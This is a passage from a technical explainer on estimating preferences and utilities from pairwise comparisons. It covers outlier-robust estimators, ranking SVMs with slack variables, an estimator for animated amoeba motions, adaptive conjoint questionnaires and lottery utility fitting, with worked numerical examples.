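A finite centre therefore requires options that lie between others. In the square example, (1, 0) lies between (−1, 0) and (3, 0), and the person prefers it to both. Small, medium and large versions of a gesture could also provide such an option if the features are joint angles and the person prefers the medium version. Kingston and Egerstedt's experiment with animated figures produced no finite centre, and they used a different estimator for that experiment.

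### One wrong answer

Suppose the person in the square example also says that (5, 0) is better than (1, 0). This is wrong, since (1, 0) is much closer to the ideal point at (1, 1). The answer implies x₁ > 3, which contradicts the correct answer x₁ < 2. The estimator returns the midpoint, x₁ = 2.5, which violates each of these two answers by 0.5. The estimate of 2.5 is outside the range of 0 to 2 that the correct answers allow.

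The resulting cost ranks (3, 0) above (1, 0), contradicting the correct answer, and (1, 0) above (5, 0), contradicting the wrong one. The mistake also affects the second feature, which it did not involve. The worst violation is already 0.5, and satisfying the other answers would not reduce it, so any x₂ between −0.5 and 2.5 is equally good. A solver could therefore return (2.5, 2.5), which violates a correct answer that no other answer contradicts.

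A wilder mistake moves the estimate further:

| Wrong answer | What it implies | Estimate of x₁ | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) preferred to (1, 0) | x₁ > 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| (5, 0) preferred to (1, 0) | x₁ > 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (9, 0) preferred to (1, 0) | x₁ > 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| (101, 0) preferred to (1, 0) | x₁ > 51 | 26.5 | 24.5 |

The mistake in the first row is hard to detect because it doesn't contradict any other answer. It cuts the square down to a narrow strip, and the estimator returns the middle of that strip with a negative z, the same sign it would give if every answer were correct.

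Even careful people can make the most damaging mistakes. Someone whose ideal point is (1, 1) may find (100, 0) and (101, 0) equally bad and choose the second by chance. That answer implies x₁ > 100.5 and moves the estimate to 51.25. Dividing by ‖n‖ makes this near-tie count as much as a comparison between two very different options.

Even if a thousand people prefer (1, 0) to (3, 0), the estimate with the mistake about (5, 0) is still 2.5, because repeating an answer does not change the maximum. The estimator is therefore robust to small shifts, but a single outlier can move the estimate any distance.

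Computer vision researchers had the same problem when they reconstructed scenes from several photographs by minimising the largest error. Sim and Hartley (2006), in *Removing Outliers Using the L∞ Norm*, write that this method is "in essence, fitting the outliers and not the good data". But they prove that, for a wide class of such problems, the measurements with the largest error must include at least one outlier, so repeatedly discarding those measurements eventually removes all the outliers.

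The same reasoning works for comparisons if the correct answers are consistent with each other and z is positive. The answers with the worst violation determine z, and correct answers alone could not make it positive, so at least one of those answers must be wrong. In the example, those answers are x₁ < 2 and x₁ > 3. Discarding both removes the mistake but also the only upper limit on x₁, so the method needs some spare answers. If the person had also preferred (1, 0) to (3.2, 0), the limit x₁ < 2.1 would remain, and the new estimate of x₁ would be between 1 and 1.1. This procedure would miss the mistake in the first row of the table, where z is negative.

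### Adding up the violations

A different remedy is to minimise the sum of the violations, counting satisfied answers as zero:

minimise Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ(x)).

This is still a linear program, with one extra unknown for each answer. In the example with the mistake about (5, 0), every x₁ between 2 and 3 gives the same total violation of 1, because moving right increases one violation by as much as it reduces the other. If the person gives the correct answer x₁ < 2 twice, moving right from 2 adds two units of violation for every unit it removes, so the estimate is 2. It stays at 2 even if the wrong answer implies x₁ > 51.

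Like the logistic loss, this penalty grows only linearly for large errors, which makes a fit less sensitive to outliers, as Boyd and Vandenberghe explain. A majority of correct answers can outweigh a wrong one, whereas with the maximum only the worst answers affect the fit.

Boyd and Vandenberghe compare the two approaches on 100 contradictory inequalities with 50 unknowns. Minimising the largest violation satisfied 39 of them, and minimising the sum satisfied 79. This is partly because the first program has 51 unknowns, including z. At a corner of its permitted region, at least 51 constraints hold exactly, so at least 51 inequalities share the same worst violation and no more than 49 can be satisfied. Minimising the sum has no such limit and can leave a few inequalities badly violated to satisfy the rest.

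Without the division by ‖n‖, an answer counts in proportion to the distance between its two options. The wrong answer about (5, 0) and (1, 0) would then count twice as much as the correct one about (1, 0) and (3, 0), so two such correct answers would only tie with it. It would take more than 50 of them to outweigh a wrong answer about (101, 0) and (1, 0).

When the answers are consistent, the sum is zero throughout the feasible set, so it does not favour the centre over the edge. Even in the example with the repeated answer, minimising the sum gives x₁ = 2, where (1, 0) and (3, 0) tie, although the true value is 1. Replacing max(0, v) with max(0, 1 + v) penalises any answer that does not hold by at least one unit. This is the hinge loss, with the margin measured as a distance, and in this example it returns (1, 1) despite the mistake. It works this well because one unit is exactly the radius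 of the largest ball in the square. With a margin of half a unit, x₁ would be 1.5, and a designer would not normally know the right margin in advance.

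## Motion preferences, 2011: when the best is a direction

Some preferences have no best amount. If a listener always prefers the louder of two drums, the answers rule out low volumes but never set an upper limit. The feasible set is then unbounded, and a search for its Chebyshev centre can keep moving away from every boundary. For this case, Kingston and Egerstedt proposed a second estimator in their 2011 paper, which estimates the best direction in which to change a movement instead of a best movement.

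### The direction that satisfies every answer fastest

Let v be a direction, written as a vector of length one. As before, n is the preferred option minus the rejected one, and each answer requires the ideal point x to satisfy n·x > c. A point that starts at the origin and travels a distance t along v ends up

(t n·v − c) / ‖n‖

beyond the plane, where a negative number means that it is still on the wrong side. Dividing by t gives the average speed at which the point has moved in the right direction. As t grows, c/t vanishes and this speed approaches n·v / ‖n‖. The estimator chooses the direction in which the slowest answer improves as fast as possible:

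maximise q, subject to nᵢ·v ≥ q‖nᵢ‖ for every answer i, and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

This is a *second-order cone program*, a type of convex program that can limit the length of a vector as well as impose linear constraints. Requiring v to have a length of exactly one would make the problem non-convex, because the surface of a ball is not a convex set. The program therefore allows shorter vectors. If some direction satisfies all the answers, the solution still has length one, because lengthening v raises q.

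The quantity n·v / ‖n‖ is also the cosine of the angle between v and n. The estimator therefore picks the direction v that minimizes the largest angle between v and any of the differences.

An unbounded feasible set does not always contain such a direction. If a listener's answers place the ideal volume between 0 and 2, and the tempo never varied within a pair, the feasible set is an infinitely long strip. Moving the volume away from one limit brings it closer to the other, so the best q is 0. The Chebyshev program still works here, since the largest ball has a radius of 1 and every centre has a volume of 1. Kingston and Egerstedt overlook this case when they write that the program is ill-posed whenever the feasible set is unbounded.

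To get a cost from the direction, they place the ideal point at a distance t along v and let t grow. The squared distance from an option y is

‖y − tv‖² = ‖y‖² − 2t y·v + t².

The last term is the same for every option, so they drop it. Dividing the rest by t leaves ‖y‖²/t − 2 y·v, which approaches −2 y·v as t grows. This limiting cost is linear, and the matching reward is y·v, with the entries of v as its weights. Options with equal cost lie on a sphere around the ideal point, which looks flatter the farther away that point is. Jamieson and Nowak also note that the ideal-point model includes linear functions.

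Kingston and Egerstedt introduced the ideal point to avoid linear rewards, but their method still produces a linear reward when the feasible set is unbounded.

### Scaling every difference to length one

The new estimator is a support vector machine in disguise. If w = v/q, the constraints become

(nᵢ / ‖nᵢ‖)·w ≥ 1 for every answer i.

Since v has length one, w has length 1/q, so maximizing q minimizes the length of w. The standard support vector machine for comparisons also finds the shortest w, subject to nᵢ·w ≥ 1. The 2011 estimator differs only in that it first scales each difference to length one.

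Scaling the differences can change the result a good deal. Suppose two answers have the differences (1, 0) and (0, 4). The standard machine requires w₁ ≥ 1 and 4w₂ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0.25). After scaling, the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the solution is (1, 1).

| | Standard machine | 2011 estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the direction and the first axis | 14° | 45° |
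| Smallest rotation that makes an answer a tie | 14° | 45° |
| Smallest margin, with weights of length one | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The standard machine gives the second feature little weight because a small weight already produces a margin of 1 on a difference of 4. A slight error in the weights could therefore contradict the second answer. The 2011 estimator tolerates the largest possible error in the weights. The standard machine tolerates larger errors in the features, since either difference could shift by 0.97 in any direction before the fitted preference reversed. Kingston and Egerstedt illustrate the contrast with random points in a square, but they don't measure which method comes closer to the true direction on average.

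The 2011 estimator is also a Chebyshev centre, but of a different set. The weight vectors that agree with all the answers form a cone, and q is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the cone with its centre at most one unit from the origin. *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (2015) describes the support vector machine's solution as a rescaled Chebyshev centre for the same reason.

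A Bradley–Terry fit can approach the same direction when some set of weights agrees with every answer. If gradient descent then minimises the logistic loss without a penalty on the weights, they grow without limit, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights converges to that of the standard support vector machine. For the two answers above, the direction would approach 14°, or 45° if one scaled the differences first. The convergence is very slow, so a fit that stops early may give a different direction.

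Researchers still scale differences in this way. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) uses differences and weight vectors, both of length one, to learn a linear reward from a teacher who makes no mistakes. With such a teacher, scaling doesn't change which weights agree with the answers, because it never changes the sign of a margin. It only affects which of those weights the method chooses.

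A related problem arises in language-model training. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that the size of the update from one comparison depends on how wrong the reward model's prediction is and how far apart the two responses are in the model's internal representation. A correct program and a copy with one fatal bug can have almost the same representation, so the model learns little from that pair even when it ranks them wrongly. Xie and colleagues divide each comparison's weight in the loss by this distance, relative to a running average. This improved results by more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The 2011 scaling changes the margin, whereas this method changes only how much each comparison counts.

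### Slack variables

Both machines, as described so far, need weights that agree with every answer. If the answers contain a cycle, the differences around it add up to zero, so no direction can have a positive product with all of them. The standard machine then has no solution. The 2011 program returns q = 0, and one of its optimal solutions is v = 0, which gives every option the same reward.

Earlier work had already dealt with this. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, wanted to sort documents into ranks such as "relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant". They turned every pair of documents with different ranks into a comparison and gave each comparison a *slack variable* ξ, the amount by which it may fall short of the required margin:

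minimise ‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to nᵢ·w ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i.

C sets how heavily the objective penalizes slack. At the solution, each ξ equals max(0, 1 − margin), so the objective is the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights.

Suppose the options differ in one feature. In ten answers, the person chooses the option with one more unit of it, and in one mistaken answer, the option with one unit less. Without slack, w would have to be both at least 1 and at most −1. With C = 1, the solution is w = 1, with zero slack for the ten correct answers and a slack of 2 for the mistaken one. With C = 0.1, slack is penalized less and the weight falls to 0.45, but its sign is still correct.

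Slack alone does not protect against every mistake. If the options in the mistaken answer are 20 units apart instead of one, its slack is 1 + 20w for any positive w. The solution with C = 1 then becomes w = −0.05, so one answer reverses the preference expressed by the other ten. Scaling the differences to length one prevents this, because the mistaken answer then counts no more than any other and w returns to 1. The 2011 scaling and the 1999 slack would work well together in this example, but Kingston and Egerstedt leave slack out. Scaling has the same drawback as the Chebyshev estimator, which is that a near-tie counts as much as any other answer.

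Herbrich and colleagues tested their method on 107 medical documents for one query about hormone therapy. After training on 6 to 24 of them, it ordered the rest better than a support vector machine that treated the ranks as unrelated classes.

The method became better known through web search. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) inferred comparisons from people's clicks rather than asking them. If someone reads down a list of results and clicks on the first, third and seventh, they have presumably seen the results in between and passed over them. This suggests that they prefer the third result to the second, and the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. Such evidence is noisy, so the estimator has to allow some contradictions. Satisfying as many comparisons as possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently,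 so Joachims minimises the total slack instead.

Joachims tested the fitted reward on held-out comparisons, and it got about 10% of them wrong after training on 80 queries. He then gave a search engine based on the method to about 20 colleagues and students. For each query, the engine merged its ranking with a rival's so that users could not tell which had supplied a link. When the rival was Google, users clicked on more of the learned ranking's top links in 29 queries, fewer in 13, and the same number in 46.

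Large-margin ranking is still in use. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies the hinge loss to decisions about donor hearts, aiming for each heart's best recipient to score at least one point more than every other compatible patient.

### The dancing amoebas

Kingston and Egerstedt tried their estimator on 12 movements of a computer-animated amoeba. An audience of 25 people watched pairs of them next to the motion-captured figure of a person dancing the bhangra, a folk dance from Punjab, and judged which amoeba looked more like the dancer. The resulting preference graph covers 20 of the 66 possible pairs and, as with the apples, contains one answer per pair. The paper does not report how often the 25 people disagreed.

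Using pixels as features, the researchers turned each movement into a black-and-white video, blurred every frame, and calculated inner products between the videos. The blur matters because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to measure how similar two shapes are. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) gives the example of two images that each show one disc. The distance between the images grows as the discs move apart, but once the discs no longer overlap, it stays the same however far apart they are. Blurring spreads each shape out, so shapes that narrowly miss each other still partly overlap. Since the blur works within frames, it does little to offset differences in timing, and the estimator may treat the right amoeba movement as quite different if it happens slightly late.

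The Chebyshev program was unbounded on these data, so they solved for a direction. It is a weighted combination of the 12 videos:

| Amoeba | Coefficient (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2.63 |
| 9 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 1.49 |
| Six others | −0.30 to 0.59 |
| 5 | −1.12 |
| 10 | −1.73 |
| 2 | −3.66 |

The coefficients sum to zero because the direction is a combination of differences between videos. Their absolute size depends on the scale of the pixel values, so only the ratios matter. Kingston and Egerstedt conclude that, to look like a bhangra dancer, an amoeba should above all resemble amoeba 7 and avoid resembling amoeba 2.

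However, a large coefficient does not mean a high reward. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, where A = (1, 4), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 0). The differences are (0, 4) and (1, 0), as in the earlier example, so the best direction is proportional to (1, 1), which equals 0.25A + 0.75B − C. B has three times the coefficient of A, even though the rewards of A, B and C are proportional to 5, 1 and 0. A's coefficient is small because A is far from B, and the scaling shrinks long differences. The paper gives a formula for the rewards of the 12 amoebas but reports only the coefficients, so readers cannot tell whether amoeba 7 had the highest reward.

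The paper also reports no test on new comparisons. Even with only 20 answers, it could have left out each answer in turn, fitted the direction to the other 19, and counted how often that direction predicted the missing one. The judges did not see a new movement designed to score well, which would have tested the claim that the method estimates a motion people would prefer to all others.

### What a non-empty feasible set proves

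Kingston and Egerstedt offer one piece of evidence for their model. They write that the ideal-point assumption "appears to be a good one" for this example and these features, because the feasible set is not empty. This is weak evidence because, as with the nine apples and their 15 features, only a cycle in the answers could have made the set empty.

Since 12 long videos are almost certainly affinely independent, some linear score agrees with any answers that contain no cycle. If sₖ is the score we want for video xₖ, finding the direction v that produces these scores means solving 11 linear equations:

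v·(xₖ − x₁) = sₖ − s₁ for k = 2, …, 12.

Affine independence guarantees a solution for any scores. Moving far enough along v from any starting point then satisfies all 20 answers, so the feasible set is non-empty and unbounded.

In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) had already counted the ways an art judge could rank paintings by a weighted average of their attributes. With 12 paintings and at least 11 attributes, the judge could produce all 479,001,600 rankings, barring coincidences. With two attributes, the judge could produce only 132. An ideal point is more flexible than a weighted average, but with two attributes it could still produce at most 1,992 rankings of 12 options, according to a formula Jamieson and Nowak give. If Kingston and Egerstedt had described each dance by two numbers, such as the height of its bounces and the speed of its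 turns, a non-empty feasible set would have been real evidence.

Their result therefore confirms only that the 20 answers contained no cycle. This was not a very demanding test, because a cycle needs a closed loop of pairs, and 11 comparisons can link 12 movements without forming one.

The result also doesn't show whether pixel distance is the right kind of distance. In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) consider distances that weight features differently or combine them. They prove that if each person answers no more questions than there are features, every such distance fits the answers equally well, again barring coincidences, because moving the ideal points can always compensate for a change in distance. This holds even with infinitely many people who state exactly how much they prefer one option to the other. The amoeba study meets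 the condition on the number of questions, since its videos had far more than 20 pixels.

The unboundedness has the same explanation. Depending on the choice of features, the feasible set can be unbounded even when people want a moderate amount of something. Kingston and Egerstedt instead interpret an unbounded set as a sign that people want some aspect of a motion to the largest or smallest possible degree. Suppose people prefer a medium version of a gesture to both a small and a large one. If the only feature is size, with values 1, 2 and 3, the ideal size lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the estimator can find it. If the features are pixels and the three videos are affinely independent, the feasible set is unbounded, and the estimator returns a direction that adds the medium video and subtracts the other two.

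### From a direction to a dance

The direction v still has to be turned into a movement. Starting from one of the amoeba videos and moving along v means adding some videos and subtracting others, pixel by pixel. Even a plain average superimposes the videos, like the two faint arms in the earlier example, and subtraction can also produce pixels darker than black.

Limiting the pixels to the range from black to white gives the linear reward a maximum, but not a useful one. The highest-scoring video is white at every pixel where v is positive and black wherever v is negative. It would be a flickering black-and-white pattern that no amoeba could produce.

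The reward is more useful for scoring movements that the figure can make. An animator could render many candidate dances, calculate y·v for each, and keep the best. A computer could search more systematically by adjusting the animation controls to raise the score. Although the reward is linear in the pixels, the pixels are not linear in the controls, so this search may have many local optima. Later work on controller tuning addresses the corresponding problem of optimising a fitted cost under a system's dynamics.

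## Questionnaires with contradictory answers, 2013: allowing a share of errors

A diet plan for someone with diabetes has to control blood glucose and contain food the person will eat. O'Hair writes in *Personalized diabetes management* (2013) that existing diet systems did not use individual preferences. Her system learns them from a short questionnaire, which she and Dimitris Bertsimas present in *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion* (2013). They assume a linear reward, which they call a utility. A computer chooses each question based on earlier answers, and the method allows for some of those answers to be wrong.

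### Reversing an answer

As before, answer i has the margin w·dᵢ, where w contains the weights and dᵢ is the difference in features. Each weight lies between −1 and 1. Bertsimas and O'Hair give each answer a yes-or-no variable φᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is wrong. One can write the constraints as

w·dᵢ ≥ ε − Mφᵢ and w·dᵢ ≤ −ε + M(1 − φᵢ), with φᵢ either 0 or 1.

Here ε is a small positive number that rules out ties, and M is a number larger than any margin could be. When φᵢ is 0, the left-hand constraint requires a margin of at least ε and the other has no effect. When φᵢ is 1, the roles swap and the margin has to be −ε or lower, so the program treats the answer as its opposite. A last constraint caps the share of reversed answers:

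φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N ≤ γN.

With γ = 0.1, for example, the program may reverse two answers out of twenty.

Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the differences are (1, −1), (1, 2) and (−2, −1). As in any cycle, they add up to zero, so no weights fit all three answers. If the cap allows one error, the program can reverse any of the three answers:

| Reversed answer | Example of weights that fit | Margins of the three answers | Share of all possible weights |
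|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −2, 1, 1 | 12.5% |
| (1, 2) | (0, −1) | 1, −2, 1 | 18.75% |
| (−2, −1) | (1, 0) | 1, 1, −2 | 18.75% |

Each row describes a wedge of the square of possible weights. The wedges are separate because they would meet only at (0, 0), which ε excludes. The points (0, −1) and (1, 0) each contradict one answer, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, −0.5), has margins of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so it contradicts two. The set of permitted weights is therefore not convex.

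Finding weights in such a set is a *mixed-integer program*, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers can still find the best solution with certainty by splitting the problem into cases and discarding those that cannot contain it, but the number of cases can grow very quickly. With 20 answers and at most two errors there are 211 patterns of reversals, and with 40 answers and at most four errors there are 102,091, though many of these patterns are not consistent with any weights.

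In return, a badly wrong answer, which could dominate the Chebyshev centre or a sum of slacks, counts as one reversal, the same as a small mistake. A 2024 method penalizes outliers instead of capping their number.

### How many errors to allow

The cap on the share of errors can be based on how consistently people answer repeated questions. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people asked to choose between the same risky options twice make the same choice about 75–85% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely on both occasions, a repeat rate of 80% implies that about 11% of answers are wrong.

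A cap of 10% would then be too tight. More than two of 20 answers would be wrong about 40% of the time, and in those cases the program would exclude the person's true weights. A cap of five errors would keep them 98% of the time, but it allows 21,700 patterns of reversals. A percentage cap also allows no reversals early in a questionnaire. At 10%, the program cannot reverse any answer until it has ten, so the cycle above would leave no possible weights.

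A high cap on reversed answers makes the estimate less precise even when every answer is right. Suppose two positive weights add up to 1, so that the weight p on the first feature is enough to describe the person. Four correct answers imply that p is above 0.2, above 0.4, below 0.6 and below 0.8. If no answer can be reversed, p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If one can be reversed, p can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, apart from the ties at 0.4 and 0.6. Repeating the questions about 0.4 and 0.6 and getting the same answers would restore the narrower range, because the program could not reverse both copies of either answer.

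### Choosing the next question

The questionnaire builds on a method from market research called *conjoint analysis*, in which people choose between products with different combinations of features, and researchers infer how much weight they give each feature. *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, by Toubia, Simester and colleagues, proposed adapting the questions to each person to shrink the set of possible weights as fast as possible. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, extended this to plain choices between products.

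As in Nguyen and colleagues' method, a good question has a plane that cuts the set roughly in half. It should also cut across the longest direction of the set, where the uncertainty is greatest. For two products, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the analytic centre of the set and an ellipsoid around it that approximates the set's shape.
2. Follow the ellipsoid's longest axis in both directions until it leaves the set. This gives two quite different weight vectors that both agree with the answers so far.
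3. For each of these vectors, find the product that someone with those weights would choose, subject to a budget that makes the two products score about equally at the centre.

The ellipsoid makes the method fast enough to use while someone waits for the next question. Finding the longest line inside a region with many dimensions can take far too long, but finding the ellipsoid's axes takes only a standard matrix calculation.

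Finding the analytic centre is a convex problem, since maximising the product of the distances to the boundaries is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Unlike the Chebyshev centre, the analytic centre can move when an answer is repeated. If one answer implies p > 0.4 and another p < 0.6, both centres are at 0.5. If the person gives the first answer twice, the analytic centre moves to 0.53 and the Chebyshev centre stays at 0.5.

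Bertsimas and O'Hair use the analytic centre of a set that may be in several pieces. The problem is still convex for a fixed pattern of reversals, but the program also has to choose the pattern. In the cycle example, suppose it chooses the wedge around (1, 0). A question whose options differ only in the second feature has a plane through that point. If the person prefers more of that feature, the wedge around (0, −1) disappears because it would now need two errors; if they prefer less, the wedge around (−1, 1) disappears for the same reason. Either answer also removes part of the wedge around (1, 0), so that exactly half of all the permitted weights remain.

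### Mistakes that never cause a contradiction

In the 2004 method, every question cuts through the current set of possible weights and leaves some on both sides. The set therefore never becomes empty, even after a wrong answer, so the method never detects the error.

Suppose the true value of p is 0.1 and the person wrongly answers that it is above 0.5. The next questions are whether p is above 0.75, 0.625 and so on, always inside the remaining range. The person answers them all correctly, so the range closes in on 0.5 and no two answers conflict. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2007) describes the original methods as prone to propagating response errors, and proposes a probabilistic version that accounts for such errors when choosing questions.

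Allowing one reversal also solves the problem in this example. After the wrong answer and the two correct ones about 0.75 and 0.625, every p below 0.75 is still possible, apart from ties. The next question can therefore be about 0.375. The correct answer, that p is lower, contradicts the earlier wrong answer and leaves two ranges, from 0 to 0.375 and from 0.5 to 0.625. A few more questions would decide between them.

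Toubia and colleagues measured how much errors matter by simulating 1,000 people who each answered 16 questions, each with four products. They compared their questions with random ones, a fixed balanced design, and a design tuned to a simulated pretest. If two products differed only in one feature, with one product at the best level and the other at the worst, an average person would pick the better product 99.8% of the time in the "accurate" condition and 73% of the time in the "noisy" condition. The table gives the typical error in the weights as a fraction of the average weight. The estimates come from *hierarchical Bayes*, a method that allows for wrong answers and uses other people's answers to improve each person's estimate.

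| Answers | Tastes | Random | Fixed | Pretest | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Varied | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
| Accurate | Similar | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
| Noisy | Varied | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| Noisy | Similar | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |

Adaptive questions gave the lowest error when answers were accurate and the highest when they were noisy. Even with accurate answers, they beat random questions by only 4–6%. The gain was much larger when the analytic centre served as the estimate, because it uses only one person's answers and so benefits more from well-chosen questions. With accurate answers and varied tastes, its error was 0.542 for adaptive questions and 0.812 for random ones.

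The researchers also used the method to help a business school redesign its programmes for executives. They asked 354 people 12 questions, each offering four programmes described by eight features. The analytic centre reproduced all of their choices, and hierarchical Bayes reproduced 94%. The method guarantees a perfect score even for people who click at random, so the score is not evidence of accuracy. Everyone received adaptive questions, so the study could not show whether these worked better than others.

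### Choosing an option when many utilities remain

After the last question, Bertsimas and O'Hair do not have to commit to one set of weights. They can keep the whole set W of permitted weights and choose the option x with the best worst case:

maximise, over x, the minimum of w·x over all w in W.

Researchers have since applied similar caution to uncertain rewards in reinforcement learning.

The worst case may come from a small part of W that is possible only under an unlikely combination of errors. A less cautious rule uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average reward over the worst few per cent of cases. To estimate it, the computer draws many weight vectors from W. Suppose it draws 100, and option X has a reward of 2 under one of them and 6 under the other 99, while option Y always has a reward of 3. Y is better in the worst case, but over the worst 5% of draws X averages (2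 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 5 = 5.2, so X has the higher CVaR.

Although W is not convex, this search can be. For fixed weights the reward is linear in x, and the minimum of linear functions is concave, as is the average of the lowest few. With S samples and a tail of α, the problem is

maximise t − (1/(αS)) Σₛ max(0, t − wₛ·x) over x and t,

which is a linear program if linear constraints describe the permitted options. Here the fit is the hard part and the search is easy, the reverse of the coffee example. A meal plan brings the difficulty back, because it involves yes-or-no decisions about what to eat. O'Hair uses mixed-integer optimisation to find meal and exercise plans that balance preferences against blood glucose, and the thesis demonstrates the system as an online application.

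Sampling evenly across W ignores how many errors each set of weights implies. In the example with p between 0.2 and 0.8, only the middle third of the range agrees with all four answers, so two thirds of the samples would imply a mistake. If people err 10% of the time, weights that imply no mistake are nine times as likely as weights that imply one, so the middle third should receive about 82% of the samples.

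The choice of zero point also affects which option the rule chooses. Suppose option A has features (10, 0) and option C has (4.5, 4.5). A's reward is 10p, which ranges from 2 to 8, and C's is always 4.5, so C has the better worst case. If we instead measure both rewards relative to A's, A's reward becomes 0 and C's becomes 4.5 − 10p, which can be as low as −3.5, so the rule chooses A. The answers fit both versions equally well because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

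Bertsimas and O'Hair justify their cautious rules by *loss aversion*, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. This suggests measuring options relative to what the person has now, which makes the rule favour the status quo. But the spread of w·x reflects the computer's incomplete information about the person's tastes. Someone who knows they like fish isn't gambling when they order it. So this caution is not the same as loss aversion, though it may still be sensible for a planner with little information.

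### What chosen questions can reveal

The simulations showed only modest gains over random questions, but the advantage can be far larger when the available comparisons are uninformative. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study rewards whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They distinguish predicting a person's answers from recovering the weights.

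If all answers are correct, it is possible to learn to predict new answers of the same kind from any source of comparisons. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of features and to one over the permitted error rate. Recovering the weights, however, may be impossible. If one option in every pair is better on all features, everyone prefers it whatever their weights, so the weights can't be learned from any number of answers. A model fitted to such data could predict perfectly on similar pairs and still fail when a search procedure uses it to trade one feature against another.

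If the algorithm can choose its questions freely, it can always recover the weights. Each question halves the set of possible weights along one dimension, and the algorithm continues until the set fits inside a small box. For m features and a permitted error of ε, the number of questions grows like m log(√m/ε). With ten features, about 70 questions bring the weights within 0.01 of the truth, and halving the error takes nine more. With random comparisons, halving the error roughly doubles the number of questions needed, as Massimino and Davenport found for ideal points.

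For noisy answers, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and take the majority. If the vote is close, the true weights must lie near that question's plane. They show that the total number of queries remains polynomial under the Bradley–Terry model, but with ten features, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 40 million repetitions of each question. Rewards on their scale never differ by more than 1, so even the easiest question gets the right answer only 73% of the time, and the last questions are nearly ties. They also state that the number of repetitions grows like √m/ε, but the formula implies at least m/ε². Real people would also remember their first answer and repeat it, even if it was wrong.

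Random errors can also provide information about the weights. In the earlier pairs, one option was better on every feature. If it leads by one unit on the first feature and by almost nothing on the others, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose it 73% of the time when the first feature's weight is 1 and 62% of the time when the weight is 0.5. The weight can therefore be estimated from how often people choose that option, whereas without errors they would always choose it at either weight. This works only if the model describes people's errors accurately. Someone who never makes a mistake on such an easy question would appear to have an enormous weight.

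### A utility for lotteries

Chen and Liu use these frequencies and keep the fitting problem convex. They study choices between lotteries, such as £50 for certain or an even chance of £100 or nothing. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, a rational person assigns a utility u to each amount of money and prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is a linear reward whose features are the probabilities of the payoffs and whose weights are their utilities.

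The probability of choosing lottery W over lottery Y follows the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter σ for the person's inconsistency:

P(W preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)]) / σ)).

The utility of nothing is 0 and that of the largest payoff is 1. Suppose someone faces the choice above ten times and takes the certain £50 eight times. In another ten choices, the alternative is an 80% chance of £100, and they take the £50 four times. The frequencies imply

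(u(50) − 0.5) / σ = log 4 = 1.39 and (u(50) − 0.8) / σ = log(2/3) = −0.41.

Subtracting gives 0.3/σ = 1.79, so σ is about 0.17 and u(50) is about 0.73. The person values £50 almost three quarters as much as £100, a sign of risk aversion.

In general, Chen and Liu maximise the likelihood over u and σ together. Dividing u by σ makes this problem non-convex, so they solve for γ = 1/σ and the scaled utilities u/σ instead. The loss is then the logistic loss of a linear margin. They also require the utility to be increasing and concave in the payoff, with a slope no greater than a fixed limit. These constraints are linear in the new unknowns, so the whole problem is a convex program. It solves for one utility per distinct payoff in the questions, and linear interpolation gives the rest of the curve.

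The shape conditions help if they are true, and adding more of them made the estimates more efficient in Chen and Liu's tests with a simulated decision-maker. False conditions can give badly misleading results. Suppose someone always prefers the even chance of £100 to a certain £50. No utility that obeys the conditions gives the gamble the higher value, so the best fit is γ = 0, which describes someone who chooses at random, even though this person is perfectly consistent and likes risk. Chen and Liu note that the program stays convex if one drops the condition that causes this.

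They also prove a bound on the error in the scaled utilities, and this bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. It is tighter when the questions vary the payoff probabilities in many different ways, which gives some guidance on which lotteries to ask about. The bound is extremely weak, however, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest permitted value of γ. In the example above, γ must be allowed to reach about 6. With a million answers, split evenly between the two questions, the bound would be about 19,000, although the scaled utilities lie between 0 and 6.

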